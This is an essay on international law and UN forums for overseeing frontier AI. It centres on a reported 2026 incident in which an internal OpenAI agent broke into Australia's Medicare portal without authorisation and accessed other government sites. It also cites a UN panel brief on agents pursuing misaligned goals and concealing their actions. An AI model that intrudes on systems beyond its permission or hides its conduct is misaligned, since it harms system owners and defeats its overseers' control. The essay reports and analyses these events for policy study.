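# International Forums and the Dispute over Who Oversees Frontier AI

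## Competing claims to oversee frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not the next. *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, the Australian government's security advice to its own agencies under the Protective Security Policy Framework, uses much the same definition. It warns that these models raise the risks posed by known software flaws and aging systems.

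A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train frontier models that people use almost everywhere. A model with internet access can also act on computers in countries where its developer has no office. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same system. The home state is where the developer is based. A market state is a state or bloc that regulates the system because companies sell it or people use it there. An affected state suffers the consequences of a system developed elsewhere. Many diplomats also argue that some of the risks are global and belong with a body open to every country, which in practice means the United Nations.

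No treaty establishes which of these claims takes precedence. Governments have argued over them in UN bodies, regional treaty negotiations, new organizations and summits, where the first dispute is often about who may attend.

### Jurisdiction to prescribe and to enforce

Jurisdiction is a government's legal authority over a person, company or event. International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the authority to make rules that apply to someone, from jurisdiction to enforce, which is the authority to apply those rules with state power. Enforcement includes searching an office, seizing a server, arresting a suspect or collecting a fine. A state may often legislate about conduct abroad, but its police may not act on another state's soil without that state's consent.

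The classic authority on how far a state's legal power extends abroad is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. A French steamer had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the steamer reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that only it could try him, because the steamer flew its flag. The court found no rule against the prosecution, since the deaths had occurred on a Turkish vessel, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power on foreign territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore. States later reversed the result for ship collisions by treaty, and many lawyers now expect a state to show a real connection to foreign conduct before it makes law about it. States can still make law about conduct abroad more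 freely than they can enforce it there.

Four connections matter most for AI:

- **Territory** covers conduct inside the state. Most states extend it to acts that begin abroad and finish at home, such as a shot across a border.
- **Nationality** covers a state's citizens, and companies incorporated under its law, wherever they act.
- **Effects** cover conduct wholly abroad that has substantial consequences at home. American courts developed this ground in antitrust cases against foreign cartels, and other governments resisted it for decades.
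- **Protection of the state** covers foreigners' acts abroad against a state's security or basic functions. Counterfeiting its currency is the usual example.

Two states can hold valid claims over one event on different grounds. International law then offers little beyond a loose expectation of restraint.

### The Medicare portal incident

A 2026 incident in Australia illustrates these competing claims. It involved an internal agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. According to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline that the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, built from documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from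 the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

An OpenAI agent found a way to make the Medicare web portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

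The intrusion took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Some accounts date it to 18 June, which was still the date in San Francisco. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company's security team reviewed past agent activity and had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least four weeks after recording it, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public.

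Staff noticed the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of it on 19 September, and he told the public on 23 September from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

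### The home state's claim

The United States has the clearest claim over OpenAI, based on both territory and nationality. It is also the only government involved that could enforce its law against the company's headquarters without anyone's permission. American courts can order the company to hand over records, and Congress could require developers to report every intrusion abroad within days or to keep untested agents off the open internet.

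Controlling AI at its source also has practical appeal because it protects every country at once. In *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, says that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. Only the developer and the government with power over its premises can make sure this happens.

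The difficulty is that a home state gains from its companies' success and answers to its own voters, while the harm may fall on people who cannot vote there. Relations between Washington and Canberra were already strained over this. Australia had barred children under 16 from social media, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that both Washington and the companies criticized the ban. That is weak evidence of how the United States would respond to the hacking of a foreign ministry. A home state may well act for an ally's sake, or because the same agent could enter its own websites, but the affected state would be relying on the home state's goodwill.

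### The market state's claim

A market state attaches conditions to access to its market. The most developed example is the European Union's AI Act. Article 2, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act also covers providers and deployers (roughly, organizations that use an AI system in their work) based outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

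The first rule is conventional, since a company that sells in Europe has chosen to deal with European law. The second goes further than the EU's earlier data protection law, the GDPR. As *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) explains, the GDPR reaches companies outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior. The article also notes that a recital (part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble) refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU, whereas Article 2 does not mention intention. Article 2's wording would therefore cover a company that never meant its output to reach Europe, but the recital's wording would not.

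Lawmakers wrote the output rule to stop European firms from avoiding the Act by sending data abroad, having a foreign system process it and taking back the result. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) accepts that purpose but shows that, under the rule's wording, a single piece of AI-generated content made in India and shared on social media in the EU could bring the original provider under the Act. The most serious complaint against market jurisdiction is that it can bind companies that never sought the market, under rules in which their own governments had no say. If several large markets adopted such rules, one developer would face several sets of duties for one model.

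A jurisdiction where AI companies sell their models is well placed to enforce its rules on them. The European Union's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union, and it allows fines based on worldwide turnover. A company that stays out of the market avoids most of this pressure.

The market claim gives the EU little authority over the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI had not released the agent, which was internal, and nothing suggests that anyone used its output in Europe. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether an evaluation on the live internet counts as real-world testing. The EU could hold OpenAI to the Act for the models it sells to Europeans, but it had no evident basis for demanding anything about this one. This suggests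 that rules that apply only once a model is on sale may more generally fail to cover what it does before then.

### The affected state's claim

Australia did not need a sale, because the server was its own. The Criminal Code contains an offence of unauthorized access to, or modification of, restricted data, section 478.1 in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2025). The law firm page Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Extradition and Cyber Crime* explains that this whole group of computer offences has "extended geographical jurisdiction". Under that rule, which the Attorney-General's Department's *15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A* sets out for practitioners, Australian law applies in any of these situations:

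- The conduct takes place at least partly in Australia.
- The conduct takes place wholly abroad, but a result of it occurs in Australia.
- The conduct takes place wholly abroad, and the accused is an Australian citizen or company.

OpenAI is an American company, so a prosecutor would rely on one of the first two. One defense depends on the law of the country where the conduct occurred. That defense looks weak because the United States also criminalizes intentional unauthorized access to computers, but no court has considered the defense for an AI agent.

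Jurisdiction to prescribe is thus fairly secure, but the offence itself fits the conduct badly. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to", which comes close to admitting the act. A prosecutor would still have to show that the data was restricted and that somebody had the necessary state of mind. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that AI agents were "a poor fit" for such offences. An agent has no legal personality and cannot hold intent, so the prosecutor must attribute intention or knowledge to the company or a person in it, even though nobody there may have directed or foreseen the act.

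The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

Any conviction would still be subject to the limit that the *Lotus* court described. Australia can fine a company's local business and seize its local assets, but it would need American help to obtain evidence in California, and extradition applies to people, not corporations. The October hearing also depended on cooperation from abroad, though to a lesser degree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and Kwon flew in to apologize in his place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but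 avoids full public glare* (2026).

The government depended on the company for the facts as well. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. In September, Albanese had mentioned three other websites, and Marles had described the agents' dealings with them as entirely normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

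Critics' larger worry is that effects-based claims have no natural limit. OpenAI told the committee that it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents with its agents. If every country that hosts one of these organizations may set the terms on which an American company tests its models, the company could face dozens of incompatible demands, most of them made after the harm has occurred. Governments could reduce the conflict by asking for the same few things. Prompt notification is an obvious candidate, and both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic said at the hearing that they would welcome a mandatory reporting scheme.

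Australia has borrowed from the other claims. On 10 November Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in the country, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). As in the EU, the right to do business would depend on compliance. According to Information Age, a new regulator could penalize companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its agencies, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would avoid the problem of the agent's intent. Legislation is due in 2027.

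None of this would give an Australian inspector power over a data center in the United States. Partly for that reason, the government wants companies to train frontier models in Australia, where it expects to have more "access and influence". If it succeeds, Australia would hold some of a home state's territorial power. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that local training would require changes to copyright law, and Australian rights holders oppose those changes.

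### The claim for a universal body

All three of these claims belong to individual governments, and some governments cannot usefully make any of them. A small country may host no developer, buy too little to have bargaining power and lack the staff to detect an intrusion. Supporters of a universal body argue that if a failure of frontier AI could cross many borders at once, everyone exposed to it should have a say, which only such a body can give them.

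The demand is growing. Joris de Mooij reports in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Existing efforts also leave many countries out. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a paradox in which there are very many frameworks, but only a few states take part continuously in the most significant collaborations.

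The objection to a universal body is mainly that it lacks power. It has no police and no courts that can summon a company, and it can do only what its members allow. The UN General Assembly issues recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and these include the two leading home states, the United States and China. The United States is also openly opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Natorski's academic research reaches a compatible conclusion, that companies and civil society take part in AI diplomacy but states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out agreements. Most of these agreements are soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

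In the Medicare case, the UN could not directly require anything of OpenAI, but it could give Australia an audience. Albanese made his disclosure in New York on the day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Such publicity may influence a company that cares about its reputation, but OpenAI had already sent its notification, so it is hard to say what the setting added.

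### Standing in a forum

A government that cannot compel a foreign developer must persuade others, and for that it needs standing: a recognized right to take part in a forum. (Courts use the same word for the right to sue, which is a separate matter.)

A *member* belongs to an organization and can propose text, vote or withhold its consent, and run for elected posts. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size. A *party* has consented to be bound by a treaty, usually by ratifying it, and normally gains a say in how the treaty develops. A state that has signed but not ratified is a signatory and has much lighter duties. Parties are usually states, though the EU joins some treaties in its own name.

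An *observer* may attend and often speak but has no vote. The Holy See and Palestine are observers at the UN General Assembly, which lets observers address its annual debate, so an organization of 193 members can hear 194 statements. Lacking a vote matters less in a forum that works by consensus, because an observer with good technical advice can influence a draft before anyone has to take a position on it.

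An *invited speaker* has the weakest standing, appearing only once and on a subject the hosts choose. Company executives and scientists often take part this way. They can inform or embarrass the members, but they leave before the negotiation. A related provision for affected states, Article 31 of the UN Charter, allows a UN member without a seat on the Security Council to join a discussion there, without a vote, if the Council considers that the matter specially affects that member's interests. An affected state's right to be heard therefore depends on the Council's members.

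### Overlapping institutions and their legitimacy

AI is governed by what political scientists call a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with none ranked above the others. According to a September 2026 account by the Center on International Cooperation, coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's universal processes all moved forward at the same time.

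Where institutions overlap, a government can go *forum shopping*, which means taking its case to the existing venue where it expects the best result. In 1996 the United States went to the World Trade Organization to challenge Canada's protection of its magazine industry. It could have used the North American Free Trade Agreement, but that treaty exempted cultural industries.

States dissatisfied with an existing institution may found a new one to contest its rules, a practice called *competitive regime creation*. Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 partly because they thought the International Energy Agency gave too little weight to wind and solar power. The term does not cover a new body that has a different purpose or that its founders intend as a supplement, though founders have an obvious reason to describe a rival as a supplement.

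Whether anyone defers to an oversight body depends on its *legitimacy*, the acceptance of its authority as rightful. Input legitimacy comes from who took part and how. A UN General Assembly resolution has a good deal of it because every member could speak and vote, even if nothing happens afterward. Output legitimacy comes from results. The Basel Committee, which writes bank capital standards, has members from 28 jurisdictions, but many other countries apply its standards, at least partly because their supervisors think they work. A body for frontier AI would benefit from both kinds, but each government it admits may make strict rules harder to agree on.

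## The UN General Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Supporters of a universal body already have two, but neither can require anything of a company or a government. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a group of 40 experts who assess research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting that every UN member may attend. They do give standing to countries that had almost none. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, cites a 2024 UN report that found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives and only seven, all developed, belonged to every one.

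### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The panel began as a recommendation from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which advised UN Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 and 2024. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information center in Washington, the group spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international discussion and concluded that governments needed a common factual basis for it. In September 2024 the General Assembly took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact committed governments to a panel and a Dialogue but left most details to later talks.

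Diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica led those talks over several months, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by the civil society alliance CADE. Successive drafts became stricter about excluding military AI. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The third revision, dated 24 June 2025, added that the resolution did not cover the military development or use of AI. A government could still have argued that the panel was free to study a military system. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, ruled this out by limiting the activities of both bodies to non-military AI, and the Assembly kept that wording.

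Two other clauses changed between the July draft and the final text. The draft called for intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration about AI governance, to feed into a later review of the Compact. Companies and civil society groups could have endorsed the declaration too. The Assembly replaced this with "consultations" to agree on "common understandings", which could take almost any form and may lack the fixed wording of a declaration that governments can cite for years. The Assembly also capped the panel at two members per nationality and added an instruction to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

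That last addition looks like part of a bargain over how close governments should be to the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Governments could not settle on detailed operating principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

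The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a United Nations press account of the meeting, reports Iraq's statement that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities. These were robust capacity-building (help with computing power, data, skills and institutions) and a meaningful part in making the rules. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of participants other than governments.

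### What the two bodies may and may not do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel synthesizes and analyzes existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter thematic briefs. The panel can therefore report that nobody has a reliable method for controlling a highly autonomous agent, but it cannot tell governments to halt the training of such agents until somebody finds one.

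The panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The resolution does not let the panel test a model, demand documents from a developer or visit a data center. After an incident such as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, the panel could assess whatever OpenAI, the Australian government and outside researchers had published, but it could not obtain the agent's logs.

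The Dialogue is a platform for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss cooperation and share experience. It lasts no more than two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside an existing UN conference. Its stated purpose is to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and other issues, and to close digital divides. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of seven topics listed under that purpose. Others include capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. The resolution provides for discussion and a written summary but includes no procedure for adopting rules.

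The General Assembly can only recommend action to states on matters like this, so even a tougher resolution could not have given the panel power over AI developers. The Assembly could have invited governments to negotiate a treaty or asked the panel to propose standards, but it did neither.

The restriction to non-military AI appears in the resolution's preamble, which ordinarily guides how a text is read but creates no separate duty. The wording is plain, but its meaning for frontier AI is less clear, because the same general-purpose model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. The panel can presumably study such a model as a civilian product, including the harm criminals might do with it, but not its use by armed forces. Some of the most dangerous uses of the technology would then fall outside the remit of the only scientific body that answers to every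 government.

The resolution also provides no new budget. The Secretary-General must support both bodies from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may contribute if the UN makes their contributions public.

### How the UN chose the panel

The Secretary-General had to launch an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to the panel. The criteria covered expertise in AI or a related field, geographical and gender balance, and representation of countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

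More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats, or about 65 for each seat. Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026) reports that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the educational and scientific agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. Guterres announced his 40 names on 4 February 2026, eight days before the Assembly was due to decide. dpa-AFX's *UN Names New Independent International Scientific Panel On AI* (2026) reports that they included the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. Ressa later became co-chair with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award laureate. The resolution requires one co-chair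 from a developing country and one from a developed country.

The nationality cap restricts the United States and China most, since each has far more than two leading AI researchers. It does less to limit the industry's presence. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The caps allow this as long as the four come from at least two companies and hold at least two nationalities.

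### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly usually approves appointments of this kind without a vote, but this time the United States requested a recorded vote. The list passed with 117 votes in favor. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that Washington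 also objected because it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and because it was concerned about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

The charge of overreach fits the resolution poorly, since the panel cannot regulate anyone or even recommend regulation. The charge makes more sense as a worry about the future. Assessments by the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), became the factual basis for treaty negotiations, so a government that wants no treaty on AI has some reason to resist the AI panel. The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss, because the public selection criteria do not show why 40 people met them better than 2,560 others.

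Ukraine supported the panel and joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but objected to one member, an expert whom Russia had nominated. The Ukrainian delegate said that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without rejecting the other 39.

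The UN's account of the meeting contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia, and any motive attributed to them would be a guess.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote. The group wanted international frameworks that guaranteed developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, and it saw the panel as a step toward them. China added separately that the panel should treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The resolution had not set rules for writing reports, using evidence or handling disagreements, and the United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree on such rules and publish them.

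Governments let the AI resolution through without a vote but then fought over appointments to the panel. Part of the explanation is that adoption without a vote shows only that no government asked for one. On the same morning in August 2025, the United States forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. It could have done the same with the AI resolution, but it had little to lose by letting it pass, because the text named no panel members, required no new spending, excluded military AI and barred the panel from prescribing policy.

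In February the Assembly had to approve the panel's members. The vague wording that Oweke describes had postponed the arguments about who should influence the panel, and they resumed once there was a list of names. This fully explains Ukraine's abstention, because there was no Russian nominee to object to in August. It explains only half of the American position. The objection to the selection process was new, but the objection to the UN's mandate applied just as well in August, and the American representative did not explain in her recorded remarks why her government had kept quiet then. The vote did Washington little harm, since the United States has no veto in the General Assembly and put its opposition on the record despite losing 117 to 2.

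### The first report and the argument about independence

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the Dialogue opened. Four months is extremely fast for such a body. Oweke notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each round of assessments, and its biodiversity counterpart takes about three. In both of those bodies, governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. This slows the work but makes it harder for governments to disown the summaries they have approved. The AI panel has no such step, so it can report quickly and frankly, but governments are free to ignore its findings.

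The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety and governance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its central problem is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems were still lacking. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports the panel's warning that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents failing to do so were accumulating. The panel also linked flattering chatbots that confirm whatever a user already believes to severe mental health incidents, including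 deaths.

The panel made no recommendations on what governments should do. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicize the panel and threaten its role as a source of evidence. The resolution also supports leaving recommendations out. Guterres was not bound by this restriction and told governments at the launch, "do not wait."

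The refusal protects the panel from the American charge that the UN is regulating by stealth. However, the report argues that waiting for clear evidence may be dangerous, and the panel's mandate prevents it from saying what to do instead.

The panel's mandate leaves it wide latitude in choosing subjects. It had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but its first thematic brief, published in September, was about the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, uses "loss of control" for cases in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue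 it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

The brief also describes how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase that diplomats associate with the Security Council, which met on frontier AI two days later. None of this is a formal recommendation, but a government could easily read it as one.

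Critics have concentrated on the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel has not shown that it is free of either industry or states. They are researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that first proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea. Their main complaints are these:

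- The report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions.
- The panel has not published its members' declarations of interests.
- The report presents a broad consensus with the remark that "no member endorses every point", and does not show where members disagreed.
- The panel warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet many of its claims about what AI can do rest on evidence from developers or organizations close to them.
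- The report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems without explaining how the panel chose its priorities.

They say explicitly that this is no evidence of capture. The point about interests seems to me the hardest to answer.

The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, so outsiders cannot check them. Four members work mainly for companies whose products the panel assesses. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

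The worry about interference by states has less support. No government approves the panel's text, so states can influence it only in limited ways, through nominations, funding and the renewal of the panel's mandate. The location of the panel's staff is a better reason for concern. Oweke recalls that governments preferred to draw on many UN agencies rather than give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to Tucker and colleagues, the secretariat is nonetheless in that office, which has its own policy agenda.

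The Hugging Face attack came within days of the critique and made the panel's attention to frontier systems look more reasonable. But the critique also objected that readers cannot tell how the panel ranked its topics, and the attack did not resolve that objection. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, deliberations and disagreements. They also want a conflict-of-interest committee that can exclude members from particular discussions, and pooled funding so that no country's money is tied to a particular product. The panel does not appear to have replied publicly.

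### The Geneva session of July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. According to IT-Online, Tammsaar hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where governments agreed on the UN Charter.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations. All 193 UN members could have attended, but by the co-chairs' figures at least 30 did not. Tanner and colleagues nevertheless call the Dialogue the first international AI forum in which all 193 sat at the same table.

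The co-chairs had prepared for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

The rankings come from people and organizations that chose to write in, so they are not a survey of world opinion. A government that puts capacity first may still care about safety. A ministry with no specialists or computing power cannot test a foreign model, and it may reasonably think it needs specialists before it can have a safety policy. Still, the ranking matches what the Group of 77 has asked for since the negotiations. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, so a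 frontier safety proposal that offers them nothing else will struggle to win support there.

The United States sent a working-level speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She emphasized AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or on its periphery. The second description seems fairer, given her rank and the absence of any minister in these accounts. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, spoke for the EU. He called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU had defended the panel's independence since the negotiations, so its position was consistent, but it asked other governments for little they had not already accepted.

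Guterres used the opening to renew his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject that the Dialogue itself may not take up. Aneja and Gupta object that the use of AI in war and in domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussions. The resolution explains why war was missing but not why surveillance was, since surveillance by a civilian agency falls within the topic of human rights.

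### What the co-chairs' summary commits states to

The summary of the first Dialogue does not commit governments to anything. Under the resolution, the two co-chairs draft it, and governments do not negotiate the wording, vote on it or sign it. A government that dislikes a sentence can say that it reflects the co-chairs' view of the meeting. The summary's practical use is to inform the second Dialogue, whose co-chairs must take it into account.

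The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four "areas of emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits, and that closing them takes sustained investment. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN is well placed to bring them together.

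Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, and most groups other than governments had ranked safety first, but it is not among the four areas of convergence. The risks of frontier systems are covered only by the general phrase about weighing opportunities against risks. The co-chairs may have found less agreement on safety, which is also the subject on which governments would have to ask the most of the United States and China.

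More broadly, Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and civil society had documented most of these harms long before the Geneva meeting, and that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to set expectations for frontier companies, including mandatory disclosures. Participants could discuss these under the current mandate, but imposing them would take national laws or a treaty.

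### The General Debate of September 2026

Interest in AI at the General Assembly has grown much faster than the UN's powers over it. In the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres recalled that when he mentioned AI to the Assembly in 2017, only two other leaders did. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, or about 66 percent. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of more than 60 percent from the Assembly president's spokesperson and a separate tally of 122 countries, but the differences are too small to matter much.

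Not every speech that mentioned AI endorsed UN oversight. Donald Trump said in his that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained in the same debate that a handful of companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel.

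Developing countries also disagreed among themselves about how to govern AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every state should have a chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. South Africa wanted an African role in writing those rules and tied its claim to the continent's critical minerals. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies. Nigeria's vice president said that his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate preemptively. All five countries belong to the Group of 77. The group can hold a common position on the panel because its members agree that they should have more capacity and more say,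 but they have no shared view of how strictly anyone should control frontier models.

The capacity they want is growing slowly. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network had 27 centers of excellence in five regions by November 2026. The global fund that Guterres had suggested was still a proposal at that point.

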